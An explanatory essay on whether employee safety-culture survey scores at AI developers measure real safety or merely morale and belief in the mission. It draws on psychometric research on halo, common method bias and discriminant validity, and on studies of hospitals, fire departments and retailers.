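# Do AI lab safety culture scores measure safety, or morale and belief in the mission?

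## What does it mean for a safety score to be distinct from morale?

In a safety culture survey, employees rate how far they agree with statements about how seriously their organisation takes safety, and their answers are averaged into a score. Such surveys are common in health care, transport, mining and energy, and some researchers and regulators now want them at the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. But employees who enjoy their work, trust their managers or believe in the company may give high ratings regardless of how safe the company is.

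Suppose two AI developers run the same survey and both score 4.3 out of 5. At the first, staff saw their managers hold back a model for six weeks because a test for dangerous capabilities had gone badly, and they answer with that in mind. At the second, nobody can remember a late launch. Staff there like their colleagues, admire the chief executive and think the company does some good in the world, and they agree with the survey's statements about safety too, perhaps sincerely. An outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell which lab is which.

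A safety score is distinct from morale to the extent that it would fall if the company stopped prioritizing safety but employees stayed cheerful, and would hold steady if employees became miserable but launch decisions stayed just as careful. Nobody can run that experiment on a real company, so researchers have to study the question indirectly, which requires some definitions.

### Safety, morale and mission

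Safety culture means the shared values and practices that decide how an organisation treats safety when it competes with other goals, such as speed or revenue. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, in which safety gets the attention it deserves "as an overriding priority". Safety climate is narrower and means employees' shared perceptions of the priority given to safety. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) treats climate as the surface of culture. People can report their perceptions on a form, but they are partly unaware of the assumptions underneath. The paper also notes that many studies of "safety culture" use questionnaires that measure climate. So most safety scores, whether for a person, a team or a whole organisation, record what staff perceive.

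*The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2017) presents a 30-statement questionnaire for use in any industry. Employees rate statements such as "My supervisor places a strong emphasis on workplace safety" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Another statement, about whether the workgroup's reward system "promotes high performance only when work is conducted safely", comes closer to culture because it includes a competing goal. The researchers rejected candidate statements such as "My job is hazardous". How dangerous a job is differs from how much priority its managers give to safety.

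Morale here means both job satisfaction, which is how favourably a person judges their job, and employee engagement, which is a positive state of energy, dedication and absorption in the work. *Beyond redundancy* (Hartman, 2026) gives "All in all, I am satisfied with my job" as a typical item for satisfaction and "I am enthusiastic about my job" as one for engagement.

Mission enthusiasm is the belief that the organisation's purpose is important and that this organisation is the right one to pursue it. Measuring it would take at least two survey items, perhaps "What we are trying to do matters to the world" and "We are the right company to do it". It is distinct from morale because an exhausted engineer who is thinking of leaving may still believe in the mission completely.

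The satisfaction item is clearly worded to be about the respondent's own feelings, and the safety item to be about what a supervisor does. Any confusion between the two would be in how people answer them.

### Correlation and reliability

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. If the correlation between satisfaction and safety scores is 0, knowing how satisfied people are doesn't help predict their safety scores with a straight-line rule. If it is 1, satisfaction scores predict safety scores exactly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common, so a correlation of 0.6 would mean that they share 36% of their variation.

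Some of the remaining 64% would be noise, because people misread statements, hesitate between a 3 and a 4, or answer on a bad day. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error of this kind, so if a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, 15% of the variation in its scores is noise. Researchers commonly estimate reliability by correlating two nearly identical measurements, such as scores on two halves of one questionnaire.

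Reliability is no evidence about what a questionnaire measures. A "safety" questionnaire could be extremely reliable even if it measured only fondness for the company.

### Campbell and Fiske's test

Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure is distinct from measures of other things it might be confused with. The idea goes back to Campbell and Fiske (1959), *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Psychologists at the time usually rejected a test because it failed to correlate with things it should correlate with. Campbell and Fiske insisted that a test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. "One cannot define without implying distinctions", they wrote. Anyone who proposes a new quality is assuming that it differs from the qualities already named, and someone has to check that it does.

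Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising other people's mental states. If social intelligence were a separate trait, those parts should have correlated more strongly with one another than with a test of mental alertness. They correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47 with the parts of the mental alertness test that used a similar format. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data totally failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

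The remedy they proposed was to measure several qualities, each by several methods, and to lay out all the correlations in one table. Applied to safety and morale, that could mean a staff survey covering both, plus an outside team that rates both after interviews and a look through the company's decisions. The survey's safety score should then meet three demands:

- It should correlate clearly with the outside team's rating of safety.
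- That correlation should be higher than the one between the survey's safety score and the outside team's rating of morale.
- Ideally it should also be higher than the correlation between safety and morale within the survey itself.

The last demand is hard to meet, and Campbell and Fiske found that measures commonly failed it. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, close to their reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.80, so the children were barely separating a courteous classmate from an honest one. Their courtesy ratings correlated at just 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. (That test had a reliability of 0.28, so the children should not take all the blame for the 0.13.)

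A second method is needed because a high correlation within one method is ambiguous. Campbell and Fiske reprint interview data in which people's attitudes towards their father and towards their boss correlated at 0.64, which on its own would suggest a general attitude to authority. The researchers had also measured both attitudes with a checklist of traits, and the interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10, so the second method did not support a general attitude to authority.

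A high correlation between safety and morale scores from a single questionnaire also doesn't show whether the two scores measure the same thing. They might, or they might measure two things that really do go together. The correlation may also arise because respondents' mood, or their overall impression of the company (psychologists call this halo), influenced all their answers.

### Distinct does not mean uncorrelated

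A safety score can be distinct from morale and still correlate with it, just as height and weight are different things that correlate. Safety and morale probably ought to correlate, because competent managers tend to do many things well at once, and people who went into AI partly out of concern about its risks will presumably be happier at a company that takes those risks seriously. Even a flawless measure of safety climate would then rise and fall with morale to some degree.

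Campbell and Fiske also allowed for some overlap. They thought that perhaps the most anyone can hope for in practice is "relative validity", meaning some variation specific to one quality, beyond what the shared method produces. For a safety score, the useful questions are how much variation is left after removing what it shares with morale, and whether that remainder is related to safety. Analysts have formal tests for the first question, but the second needs information from outside the survey.

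### Two names for one thing

If two measures fail this sort of check, believing that they differ because they have different names is what psychologists call the jangle fallacy. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives the example of "grit" and "conscientiousness", which can both be measured with the statement "I finish whatever I begin". The opposite error is the jingle fallacy, in which one name covers different things. According to *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, a database of psychological tests contains 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale".

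Morale research also has a jangle problem, where different names may refer to the same thing. Hartman compares items for satisfaction, engagement, "work passion" and "love of the job", and they look very similar. This is one reason to treat satisfaction and engagement together here.

The sceptic makes a jangle claim about safety surveys, which is that "safety climate" is largely a second name for how people feel about their employer. The claim isn't far-fetched, because something similar has happened in safety research. Beus and colleagues asked workers in three samples about safety climate and about how safely their group behaved, and the two sets of answers correlated so highly that the researchers called them "empirically indistinguishable". They suggest some innocent reasons, such as that both sets of statements concerned the same workgroup and that people judge priorities partly by watching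 what their colleagues do. Still, the overlap appeared even with careful researchers and a carefully built questionnaire.

One way to test a jangle claim, that two measures are the same thing under two names, is to check whether they relate to other variables in the same way. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, recommends hypothesising which outside variables should correlate equally with the two measures and which unequally. For an AI developer, one might predict that engagement scores correlate with resignations, and safety scores with how often a bad test result delays a launch. If engagement scores predicted those delays as well as safety scores did, there would be a strong case that the two measure the same thing.

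### Why accident records cannot settle it for AI developers

In older industries, the obvious third variable is accidents. The EU Agency for Railways' *Introduction to the European Railway Safety Culture Model* (2020) gives accident frequency as the common measure of safety performance in high-risk organisations. Beus and colleagues could compare their scores with incidents that an employer had recorded before and after the survey, and workgroups with poorer safety climates had more incidents. A safety score that predicts injuries is useful even if people never agree on what to call it.

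AI developers cannot do this for the events that matter most. Wasil and colleagues worry about harms such as AI-enabled biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control, and for both they suggest 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit on acceptable risk. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above 3/*n*. If we treat the suggested limit as a yearly one for a single company, that company would need 300,000 years without a catastrophe to show from its record alone that it was under the limit. Ten companies pooling their records would need 30,000 years each.

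Relating catastrophes to survey scores is even harder, because it would require several companies that had suffered one and several that had not. A company with a high score also can't take much reassurance from having avoided catastrophe so far. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had eroded on earlier flights. He wrote that the fact that this had not caused a disaster before was "no guarantee that it will not the next time".

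Smaller incidents and near misses do happen at AI developers and are worth counting, but the count depends on staff noticing and reporting them. The cautious lab may well log more incidents than the happy lab because its staff speak up, in which case a naive comparison would wrongly rank the happy lab as safer. With so little to check a safety score against, we have to interpret it mostly by how it relates to other measures, and morale is the obvious one to start with.

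Regulators may have to decide whether safety scores measure something distinct from morale before researchers have settled the question. Wasil and colleagues propose requiring developers of high-risk AI to make a positive case for their own safety, which could include "sufficiently high scores on safety culture assessments" by independent parties. They base this on the nuclear industry, where visiting experts also observe operations, read documents and examine past decisions, so a survey would be only one part of the assessment.

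Developers can follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects those who sign to get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The text of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives examples of what would indicate one, including anonymous surveys which find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. An examiner could check the last two by asking factual questions. But whether staff feel comfortable may depend a good deal on whether they like and trust their managers, so a lab with high morale would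 probably do very well on that measure.

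## Why might staff who like their employer rate its safety highly?

An engineer enjoys working at an AI company and strongly agrees that it puts safety first. Her good opinion of the company may have inflated her rating, or the rating may be accurate and the company's care over safety may be one reason she likes it. At least six explanations could account for why the two opinions tend to go together, and only some of them are reasons to distrust the rating.

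### Halo

Suppose the engineer has never attended a launch meeting. A survey asks whether she agrees that there are "no major shortcuts taken when worker health and safety are at stake", a statement that Hahn and Murphy (2008), in *A short scale for measuring safety climate*, used with staff in the nuclear industry. She has little to go on except her general impression of the company, so if that impression is good, the halo effect will probably lead her to agree.

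Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He found that army officers' ratings of aviation cadets' physique correlated at 0.31 with their ratings of intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought that correlations like these were too high and too similar to reflect the cadets' actual traits. The officers seemed to have judged each man as generally good or generally poor, and to have let that judgement influence their ratings of his individual traits. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, describes the same habit in judges who rate a person they like high on every favourable ability, which makes ratings of unrelated abilities highly correlated.

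Some of the overlap may have been real, since fit cadets perhaps made somewhat better leaders. Psychologists call this true halo, as opposed to illusory halo, which exists only in the rater's judgment. A correlation between ratings can include both, and separating them requires independent knowledge of the cadets.

If the halo effect explains why happy staff rate safety highly, their safety ratings should also rise and fall with their ratings of unrelated things, such as the canteen. The effect should be strongest among people who know least about how the company makes safety decisions. Everyone in a grocery store can see whether somebody mops up a spill, but probably only a minority of staff at an AI developer see the test results for a new model or hear the argument over whether to launch it, so the halo effect may be stronger there.

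### A workplace that is good for me

In 1989, Lois James and Lawrence James argued that when people describe their workplace, they are partly making an overall judgment of whether it is good or bad for their own well-being. In their data, employees' perceptions of different aspects of work rose and fell together, and a single underlying statistical dimension, called a higher-order factor, accounted for this. In their model, according to *A Meta-analytic Integration and Test of Psychological Climate Dimensionality* (2014), this judgment influences how people see their job, workgroup, leaders and organisation.

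The same idea could extend to safety, although safety is not one of those four areas. Two engineers on the same team might see the same safety practices, but only one of them has just received a promotion and a large grant of shares. If James and James are right, that engineer will now think better of her manager and colleagues, and perhaps of the company's safety practices too. This explanation therefore predicts that safety ratings will vary with people's personal fortunes, even within one team.

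The evidence for a single factor is mixed. An earlier review by Parker and colleagues pooled many studies and supported it. But *A Meta-analytic Integration and Test of Psychological Climate Dimensionality* found little support for the existing models and settled on two dimensions, one about tasks, such as whether supervisors set goals, and one about relationships, such as how warm the workgroup is. If people hold two fairly separate opinions of their workplace, a single verdict of "good for me" can't explain everything they say about it. Their safety ratings could still be influenced by either opinion.

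### Inferring safety from success

People may also assume that a successful organisation must be doing things properly. In *Attribution of the "causes" of performance*, Staw (1974) suspected that when successful groups describe themselves as cohesive and good at communicating, they might be inferring these qualities from their results. He offered this as a general alternative to reading cross-sectional research on organisations, which measures everything at one point in time, as evidence that such qualities cause success.

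*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias* (Moody, 2005) describes an experiment by Staw in which 60 undergraduates worked in groups on a financial puzzle for 30 minutes. Staw then told some groups that they had "done quite well" and others that they had "not done too well", regardless of how they had done. The groups that heard good news rated their own cohesion and communication more highly. Another 60 students only read and listened to a description of a group at work, and their ratings followed the same pattern. Staw concluded that correlations between performance and self-reports might reflect people's "theories" of how organisations perform rather than what had happened.

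Many researchers have since run similar experiments. Moody pooled 43 comparisons with 4,013 participants and found that positive feedback raised ratings by 0.65 standard deviations relative to negative feedback. This means the average person given positive feedback gave a higher rating than about 74% of those given negative feedback. The gap was 0.98 standard deviations when people gave general evaluations and 0.52 when they reported specific behaviour. It was also larger for ratings of groups (0.86) than for ratings of leaders (0.52), which is a problem for safety surveys because many of their questions are about groups.

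These experiments all took place in laboratories with undergraduates, almost none of whom had any history with the people they rated. An employee of three years should be harder to sway with one piece of news, but she also hears good or bad news about her company every few weeks, and most of it is true.

If staff infer safety from the company's success, their safety ratings should rise after a record quarter or a well-received product launch, even if nobody has changed how the company handles safety. Because everyone hears the same news, averaging over hundreds of employees wouldn't remove the effect. This could be a serious problem at an AI developer, where launching early may be part of what made the company successful. Staff would presumably also count a run of launches without a disaster as a success, even if it was due to luck.

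### One person filling in one form

Common method variance is variation in answers that comes from how researchers measure something rather than from the thing itself. Podsakoff and colleagues catalogued its many sources in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (2003). A person in a good mood may give favourable answers throughout a survey. Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown, and others adjust later answers to be consistent with earlier ones. Unlike the halo effect, these biases don't require an opinion about the company.

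Safety questionnaires can be quite vulnerable to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. All six of Hahn and Murphy's statements describe good practice, so a person who agrees with everything gets a top safety score. If the same form includes "All in all, I am satisfied with my job", that person also gets a top satisfaction score, which makes the two scores correlate a little more.

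If shared method fully explained the correlation, it should largely disappear when different people supplied the two scores, for instance if half of a team answered the safety questions and the other half answered the morale questions. It should also shrink if the same people answered the two sets of questions a month apart, although a habit of agreeing with survey statements would still affect both scores.

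Some evidence suggests that mood alone doesn't explain much of how staff rate safety. Hahn and Murphy asked hospital staff about safety and about how often they had felt low over the past 30 days, and the answers were only weakly related. Both sets of answers came from the same questionnaire, so a strong effect of mood should have shown up. The result doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing with survey statements, because the mood questions asked about frequency, not agreement. Feeling low is also different from disliking one's employer.

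### Good management as a common cause

A well-run company may be good at both safety and keeping employees happy. Managers who communicate openly and listen to their staff probably make people happier, and the same habits help them find out about hazards and deal with them. Hahn and Murphy describe this as the basic premise of research linking safety climate to general organisational climate, meaning employees' perceptions of the workplace as a whole, such as its communication, support and fairness.

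In *The impact of organisational climate on safety climate and individual behaviour*, Neal, Griffin and Hart (2000) studied 525 employees, modelled general climate as a cause of safety climate, and found a significant effect. Safety climate was in turn related to whether employees said they followed safety rules and took part in safety activities, partly because it went with greater knowledge and motivation.

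DeJoy, Schaffer and colleagues (2004), in *Creating safer workplaces*, took the idea to 21 stores of a large American retailer, where 2,208 employees filled in a questionnaire. The researchers then tried to predict each person's safety climate score, adding one set of predictors at a time:

| Predictors in the model | Share of variation in safety scores explained |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, tenure and working hours | 1% |
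| + perceived hazards, such as heat and noise | 17% |
| + perceived safety policies and programmes | 45% |
| + general organisational climate | 55% |

The questions on general climate added about 10 percentage points, even though they weren't about safety. Most of this came from communication and feeling supported by the company, and a smaller part came from having supportive colleagues. Having a say in decisions added nothing detectable. DeJoy and colleagues concluded that "good management" benefits the whole organisation, including its safety.

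A halo effect would also produce the extra 10 points. Employees who like the company are likely to agree with a general climate statement such as "the organization really cares about my well-being". The effect may even account for some of the 28 points associated with safety policies. The employees all worked for the same chain, and its policies presumably varied much less from store to store than their answers did. If two people in one store disagree about whether it offers safety training, at least one of them is reporting something other than the store's policies.

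The study also found that employees who felt supported by the company rated their own jobs as safer, even after the researchers controlled for hazards, policies and safety climate. This may be because supportive companies protect people in ways that the safety climate questions miss, or because people who feel supported answer all questions more positively.

If good management is the common cause, stores with better managers should have happier staff, higher safety scores and fewer hazards found by an outside inspector. DeJoy and colleagues couldn't check this because they analysed individuals instead of comparing stores, and every measure came from the employees themselves. They acknowledge both limitations.

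The explanation also suits a shop better than an AI developer. Accidents in a shop mostly hurt staff, so a manager who looks after the staff is already doing part of the safety work. The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people outside the company, and a manager could look after a team of engineers very well while giving those people very little thought. Open communication should still help, because engineers who can speak freely to their manager are more likely to report a worrying test result.

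### Safety as a source of morale

Staff who see their manager take a safety problem seriously may conclude that the company cares about them, and so trust it more and enjoy working there more. *The role of organizational trust in safety climate's influence on organizational outcomes* (Kath, Magley and Marmet, 2010) tested this account with 599 employees of a New England grocery chain. Employees rated whether their department manager "gives safety a high priority" and "openly accepts ideas for improving safety", and the researchers averaged the answers within each of 97 workgroups. Employees also answered questions about their trust in the company, job satisfaction and thoughts of quitting.

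When a workgroup rated its manager's attitude to safety one point higher, its members' job satisfaction was about 0.54 points higher on a five-point scale. The difference fell to 0.24 points once the researchers took trust into account. Thoughts of quitting were 0.46 points lower before that adjustment and 0.12 points lower after it, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. We would expect these results if safety affects morale largely through trust.

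Averaging by workgroup only partly removes the effect of mood on the scores. One cheerful person can't raise a large group's score very far, but some groups had only three respondents, so a person's own answer could make up a third of the group score used to predict his satisfaction. A whole workgroup may also rate its manager's attitude to safety generously because its members like her.

If the trust account is right, safety should matter more for trust in jobs where safety is a bigger issue. Kath and colleagues found this pattern, which a halo effect wouldn't obviously produce. The finding would be fairly good evidence for their account, but their measure of how much safety mattered is hard to interpret. One of its statements was that job duties "often prevent employees from acting as safely as they would like". People who scored high on the measure also reported somewhat better safety,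 more trust and more satisfaction, which is odd if their duties really got in the way of safety.

If safety raises morale, morale should improve after safety does, and a pay rise should make people happier without changing what they say about safety. At an AI developer, the effect of safety on morale might depend on who works there. Holding back a model for further tests would probably please staff who worry about its risks and annoy those who had worked weekends to release it.

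### Artefacts and real causes

Suppose a lab that rushes its launches gives everyone an extra week of holiday but keeps rushing its launches. A halo effect would raise the safety score, because staff now think better of the company in general. The score would also rise if staff are judging whether the workplace is good for them, or if the holiday has put them in a good mood on the day of the survey. Inference from success needs a different trigger, such as news of a large new investment, but it would have the same result. In each case the score rises although the lab is no safer, so the link between safety scores and morale is an artefact of how people form and report their opinions.

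If safety and morale were linked only through good management or the effect of safety on morale, the extra holiday would not change the safety score. Staff would be happier but would describe launch decisions as before. To raise the score, the company would have to give safety a higher priority. Under these two explanations, a high correlation between safety and morale is therefore harmless, and subtracting whatever the safety score shares with morale would remove accurate information.

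Good management and trust explain how an accurate score could correlate with morale, but they don't show that the score is accurate. Staff may be wrong about safety for reasons unrelated to morale, for example because managers hide bad test results from them.

Several of these processes could easily operate at once. A company might have good managers who improve both safety and morale, and its staff might then exaggerate how safe it is because they like the managers. The question is then how much of the correlation between morale and safety ratings comes from that exaggeration.

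### Why a single correlation cannot choose between them

In a hypothetical survey of many teams, safety and morale scores correlate at 0.6. (DeJoy and colleagues found 0.61 between safety climate and feeling supported by the company.) S is a team's safety score, M is its morale score and T is the priority the team really gives to safety. For simplicity, there is no random error and every quantity has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows three ways this correlation could arise. H is the team's overall impression of the company, and G is how good its management is. U is other influences on morale and is unrelated to H, G, T and V. V is influences on safety other than management and is unrelated to G. In the halo row, H is also unrelated to T.

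| Explanation | Safety | Morale | Correlation of S with M | Correlation of S with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | S = 0.77H + 0.63T | M = 0.77H + 0.63U | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Good management | S = T = 0.77G + 0.63V | M = 0.77G + 0.63U | 0.6 | 1 |
| Safety raises morale | S = T | M = 0.6T + 0.8U | 0.6 | 1 |

In the halo row, the two scores correlate at about 0.6 (0.77 × 0.77) because both contain H. The safety score shares only 40% of its variation with real safety. In the other two rows, the safety score measures real safety perfectly. The survey results look the same in all three cases, so a researcher who has only the survey can't work out the figures in the last column.

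In the model of Neal and colleagues, employees' perceptions of the general climate influence their perceptions of the safety climate. A halo effect would likewise make their general opinion of their employer influence their opinion of its safety. The two explanations differ on whether anything about safety itself has changed. Employees' opinions alone can't settle that, so collecting more variables in the same survey is of limited help.

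The retail studies use models with opposite causal directions. DeJoy and colleagues treat staff's feeling that the company supports them as a cause of safety climate. Kath and colleagues suggest that safety climate improves job satisfaction, perhaps partly by making staff feel supported. Each group found correlations that fitted its own model, but the same correlations would also fit a model with the causal direction reversed.

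Both groups recommended that researchers follow employees over time, which would help show whether safety scores change before or after morale does. This would help less with inference from success, because good news could raise both scores in the same week.

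## How closely do safety scores and morale move together?

In studies that measured both, safety scores mostly correlated with job satisfaction or engagement at 0.4 to 0.7, though some correlations with engagement were as low as 0.2. Safety scores correlated about as strongly with employees' opinions of their managers and of how well people communicate at work. Nearly all the evidence comes from hospitals, fire departments and other workplaces where mistakes can cause physical injuries.

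### Hospital staff

*Associations between safety culture and employee engagement over time* (Daugherty Biddison, Paine and colleagues, 2016) compared two staff surveys from more than 50 inpatient units in a large American academic health system. One survey measured engagement, and the other covered four domains (groups of related questions) from the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, a common hospital survey. More than 2,000 people responded in each of three periods. The correlations between engagement and the four domains ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

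Because the two surveys were independent of each other, passing moods can't explain much of the correlation. A nurse who was in a good mood for the safety survey might have been in a bad one for the engagement survey. But a lasting fondness for the hospital could still have raised both scores.

With so few units, each correlation is imprecise. For 50 units, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.43 runs from about 0.17 to 0.63, and the interval around 0.69 runs from about 0.51 to 0.81. Some of the spread between 0.43 and 0.69 may therefore be due to chance.

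Daugherty Biddison and colleagues suggested that hospitals might be able to streamline their quality improvement work, presumably because the safety and engagement surveys have so much in common. This overlap helps a hospital manager with too many surveys to act on, but it makes the safety survey less useful to an outsider who wants to learn something from it that the engagement survey doesn't show.

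Press Ganey's *Supporting patient safety culture in healthcare requires higher employee engagement* reports a much starker pattern. Press Ganey sells hospitals both safety culture and engagement surveys and recommends measuring everything with a single tool, so it benefits commercially if the two are closely linked. It divided 564,751 respondents at 3,747 facilities into quarters by their engagement scores. On questions about preventing and reporting errors, the most engaged quarter averaged between the 97th and 99th percentiles of a national benchmark, while the least engaged quarter averaged at the 1st or 2nd.

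The correlation behind Press Ganey's figures is probably weaker than the nearly perfect one they appear to show. Even if people's engagement and safety scores matched perfectly and both followed a bell curve, the average safety score in the most engaged quarter would be only at about the 90th percentile of individuals. So Press Ganey presumably compared its quarters with the averages of whole organisations, which vary much less than individual scores. If those averages had 30% of the spread of individual scores, a correlation of just 0.5 would put the most engaged quarter at about the 98th percentile and the least engaged at about the 2nd. Press Ganey's figures are therefore quite compatible with the Johns Hopkins ones.

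Press Ganey also had to drop one of its 19 safety culture questions from the analysis because the same question counted towards the engagement score.

### Firefighters

The largest study with published correlations concerns American fire departments. In *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, Geczik, Lee and colleagues (2024) analysed two waves of a survey. The correlations cover 19,645 people and 269 departments in the 2017–2018 wave, and 15,112 people and 168 departments in the 2019–2020 wave. Departments volunteered to take part, so they may not be typical.

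The survey has two safety scales of seven statements each. One is about whether the department's leadership values safety ("management commitment"), and the other is about whether the officers who directly supervise firefighters do ("supervisor support"). The same form included four statements about job satisfaction and six about engagement. Geczik and colleagues averaged the answers within each department and correlated the averages:

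| Pair of department averages | 2017–2018 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety and job satisfaction | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Supervisor support for safety and job satisfaction | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Management commitment and supervisor support | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Management commitment and self-reported safety compliance | 0.01 | −0.11 |

Both safety scales correlated more strongly with job satisfaction than with each other. Campbell and Fiske's test of social intelligence failed in a similar way. We could make a decent guess at firefighters' job satisfaction from their department's management commitment score alone, but we would have almost no idea whether they said they followed safety procedures.

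Firefighters' satisfaction could correlate with each scale more strongly than the scales correlate with each other, even if every answer was accurate. The two scales describe different people, and satisfaction presumably depends on both. A department could have a careless chief and careful captains. The compliance scores were also high almost everywhere, averaging 86 and 88 out of 100, which left less variation for anything to correlate with.

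Volunteer departments had higher average job satisfaction than career departments and scored 11 to 15 points higher on management commitment. These differences alone would produce some correlation between the two measures across the whole sample. But they can't fully explain it, because among both volunteer and career departments, those with higher management commitment scores had more satisfied staff.

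Engagement correlated less strongly with safety than satisfaction did. The survey asked about engagement separately for fires and for medical calls, and across departments the correlations with the two safety scales ranged from 0.21 to 0.53. This may be because the engagement questions were about the work itself. A firefighter can be absorbed in putting out a fire whatever she thinks of the chief, whereas her satisfaction with the job probably depends partly on him. Although satisfaction and engagement are closely related, the choice between them may noticeably affect a study's result.

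When Geczik and colleagues compared individuals instead of departments, the results differed widely between the two waves. Management commitment correlated with job satisfaction at 0.41 in the earlier wave and 0.68 in the later one. With more than 15,000 people in each wave, that gap is far too large to be sampling error. The correlation between engagement on medical calls and safety behaviour changed sign, from 0.44 to −0.14. Different departments took part in the two waves, but that seems unlikely to explain such large changes. The department figures are steadier, so they deserve more weight.

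### Other occupations

*Shaping a positive occupational safety climate in general practice teams* (2025), a study of staff in doctors' practices, found a similar correlation for job satisfaction. Staff ratings of their practice's occupational safety standards correlated with job satisfaction at 0.52. This is a rank correlation, which compares the order of people's scores rather than their exact values. The correlation with a short World Health Organization well-being questionnaire was 0.36.

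In the same study, ratings of the practice's standards correlated at 0.55 with a statement that the respondent's supervisor cares about occupational safety, and at 0.45 with a statement that the supervisor openly addresses safety problems. The correlation with job satisfaction fell between the two. Single statements contain more random error than longer scales, which lowers their correlations, so the comparison slightly understates how closely they relate to the ratings. Still, the ratings should ideally distinguish more clearly between a supervisor who talks openly about safety problems and a job that people enjoy.

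Other studies find a correlation in the same direction but give less information about its size. *Beyond Safety* (2013), a conference poster about 360 American nurses, reports a statistically significant correlation between safety climate and job satisfaction. In a sample of that size, any correlation above about 0.1 would be significant, so the one it found could be weak or strong.

*The relations of job stress dimensions to safety climate and accidents occurrence* compared safety climate with many aspects of work. Job satisfaction had the strongest correlation with safety climate when each aspect was analyzed separately, but the physical environment had the strongest relationship when all of them were analyzed together.

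The psychologist Emily Huang and her colleagues have studied truck drivers, who mostly work unsupervised. According to Oregon Health & Science University's page *Dr. Emily (Yueng-hsiang) Huang’s Safety Climate Lab*, employees at companies with a good safety climate are more satisfied and engaged, and fewer of them leave. Turnover is useful evidence because it measures what people did rather than how they answered a survey. The lower turnover would occur if safety scores reflected morale, because people who dislike their employer would both complain about its safety and quit. It would also occur if drivers left companies that really did put them in danger.

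### Opinions of the workplace as a whole

Hahn and Murphy, whose six-statement scale came up earlier, also gave it to staff at two American nuclear weapons sites. For the 1,284 people in their analysis, Hahn and Murphy report these correlations with the safety score:

| Compared with the safety score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Communication between management and staff | 0.49 |
| Involvement in the job | 0.36 |
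| Authority to make decisions | 0.32 |
| Quality of feedback | 0.30 |
| Exposure to chemicals, air pollution and disease | −0.30 |
| Negative mood | −0.15 |
| Sleep problems | −0.11 |
| Injury in the past six months | −0.10 |

Involvement is the closest of these to morale, because its three statements came from a scale of commitment to the organisation. Its correlation with safety ranged from 0.20 to 0.56 across eight occupational groups.

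Communication had the strongest correlation, which Hahn and Murphy took as support for the scale. They had predicted that safety climate would go with a good general climate, reasoning that managers convey their commitment to safety by communicating. To show that the scale measured something distinct, they checked that it was only slightly related to age, sex, education and similar characteristics, and only weakly related to mood and sleep.

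These tests were easy to pass. A job satisfaction scale might have passed them too, since satisfied employees probably also think well of their managers' communication, and satisfaction need not be closely related to sex or education. Hahn and Murphy never compared their scale with a measure of job satisfaction, which it was most likely to be confused with. The low correlation with mood matches their result for hospital staff.

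Among 1,227 hospital staff, 184 of whom reported a recent accident, higher safety scores went with fewer accidents after accounting for other variables, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Those variables included workplace cleanliness and the availability of safety equipment, and adjusting for them may have weakened the link between safety scores and accidents.

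Hahn and Murphy's analysis of the nuclear sites included mood, communication, involvement and several other variables. They report p = 0.06 for the safety score, which looks slightly too low, because their coefficient of −0.09 and standard error of 0.06 would ordinarily imply a p-value of at least 0.08, even allowing for rounding. Negative mood was clearly related to injuries in the same analysis (p < 0.001). But the injuries happened over the previous six months and the mood questions covered only the last four weeks, so this doesn't show that gloomy people have more accidents. Being injured may have made people gloomy, and it may also have lowered their opinion of the site's safety.

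Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies, so they are a better guide to the typical correlation than a single study, which can be unusual. *How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) drew on 136 studies. Across 22 samples with 32,694 people, safety climate and general organisational climate correlated at 0.52 on average.

Among general features of working life, people's relationship with their supervisor had the strongest correlation with their safety score, at 0.66, followed by relationships within the team, at 0.57. The correlation with how hazardous people thought their workplace was was only −0.29. That is partly to be expected, because a dangerous workplace can still give safety a high priority. But an employee's relationship with her supervisor predicts her safety score much better than her view of the hazards around her does.

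He and colleagues found a closer link between general climate and safety climate in health care than in other industries. After they adjusted for random error in the questionnaires, the correlation was 0.73 in health care and 0.57 elsewhere. But the correlation varied widely across the nine health care samples. He and colleagues expected most true correlations in health care to fall between 0.32 and 1.15, though no correlation can exceed 1.

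Research by He and colleagues found no consistent sign that industry-specific questionnaires separate safety from general opinions of the workplace better than general-purpose ones do. The adjusted correlation between safety climate and working relationships was 0.63 with general-purpose safety questionnaires and 0.79 with industry-specific ones.

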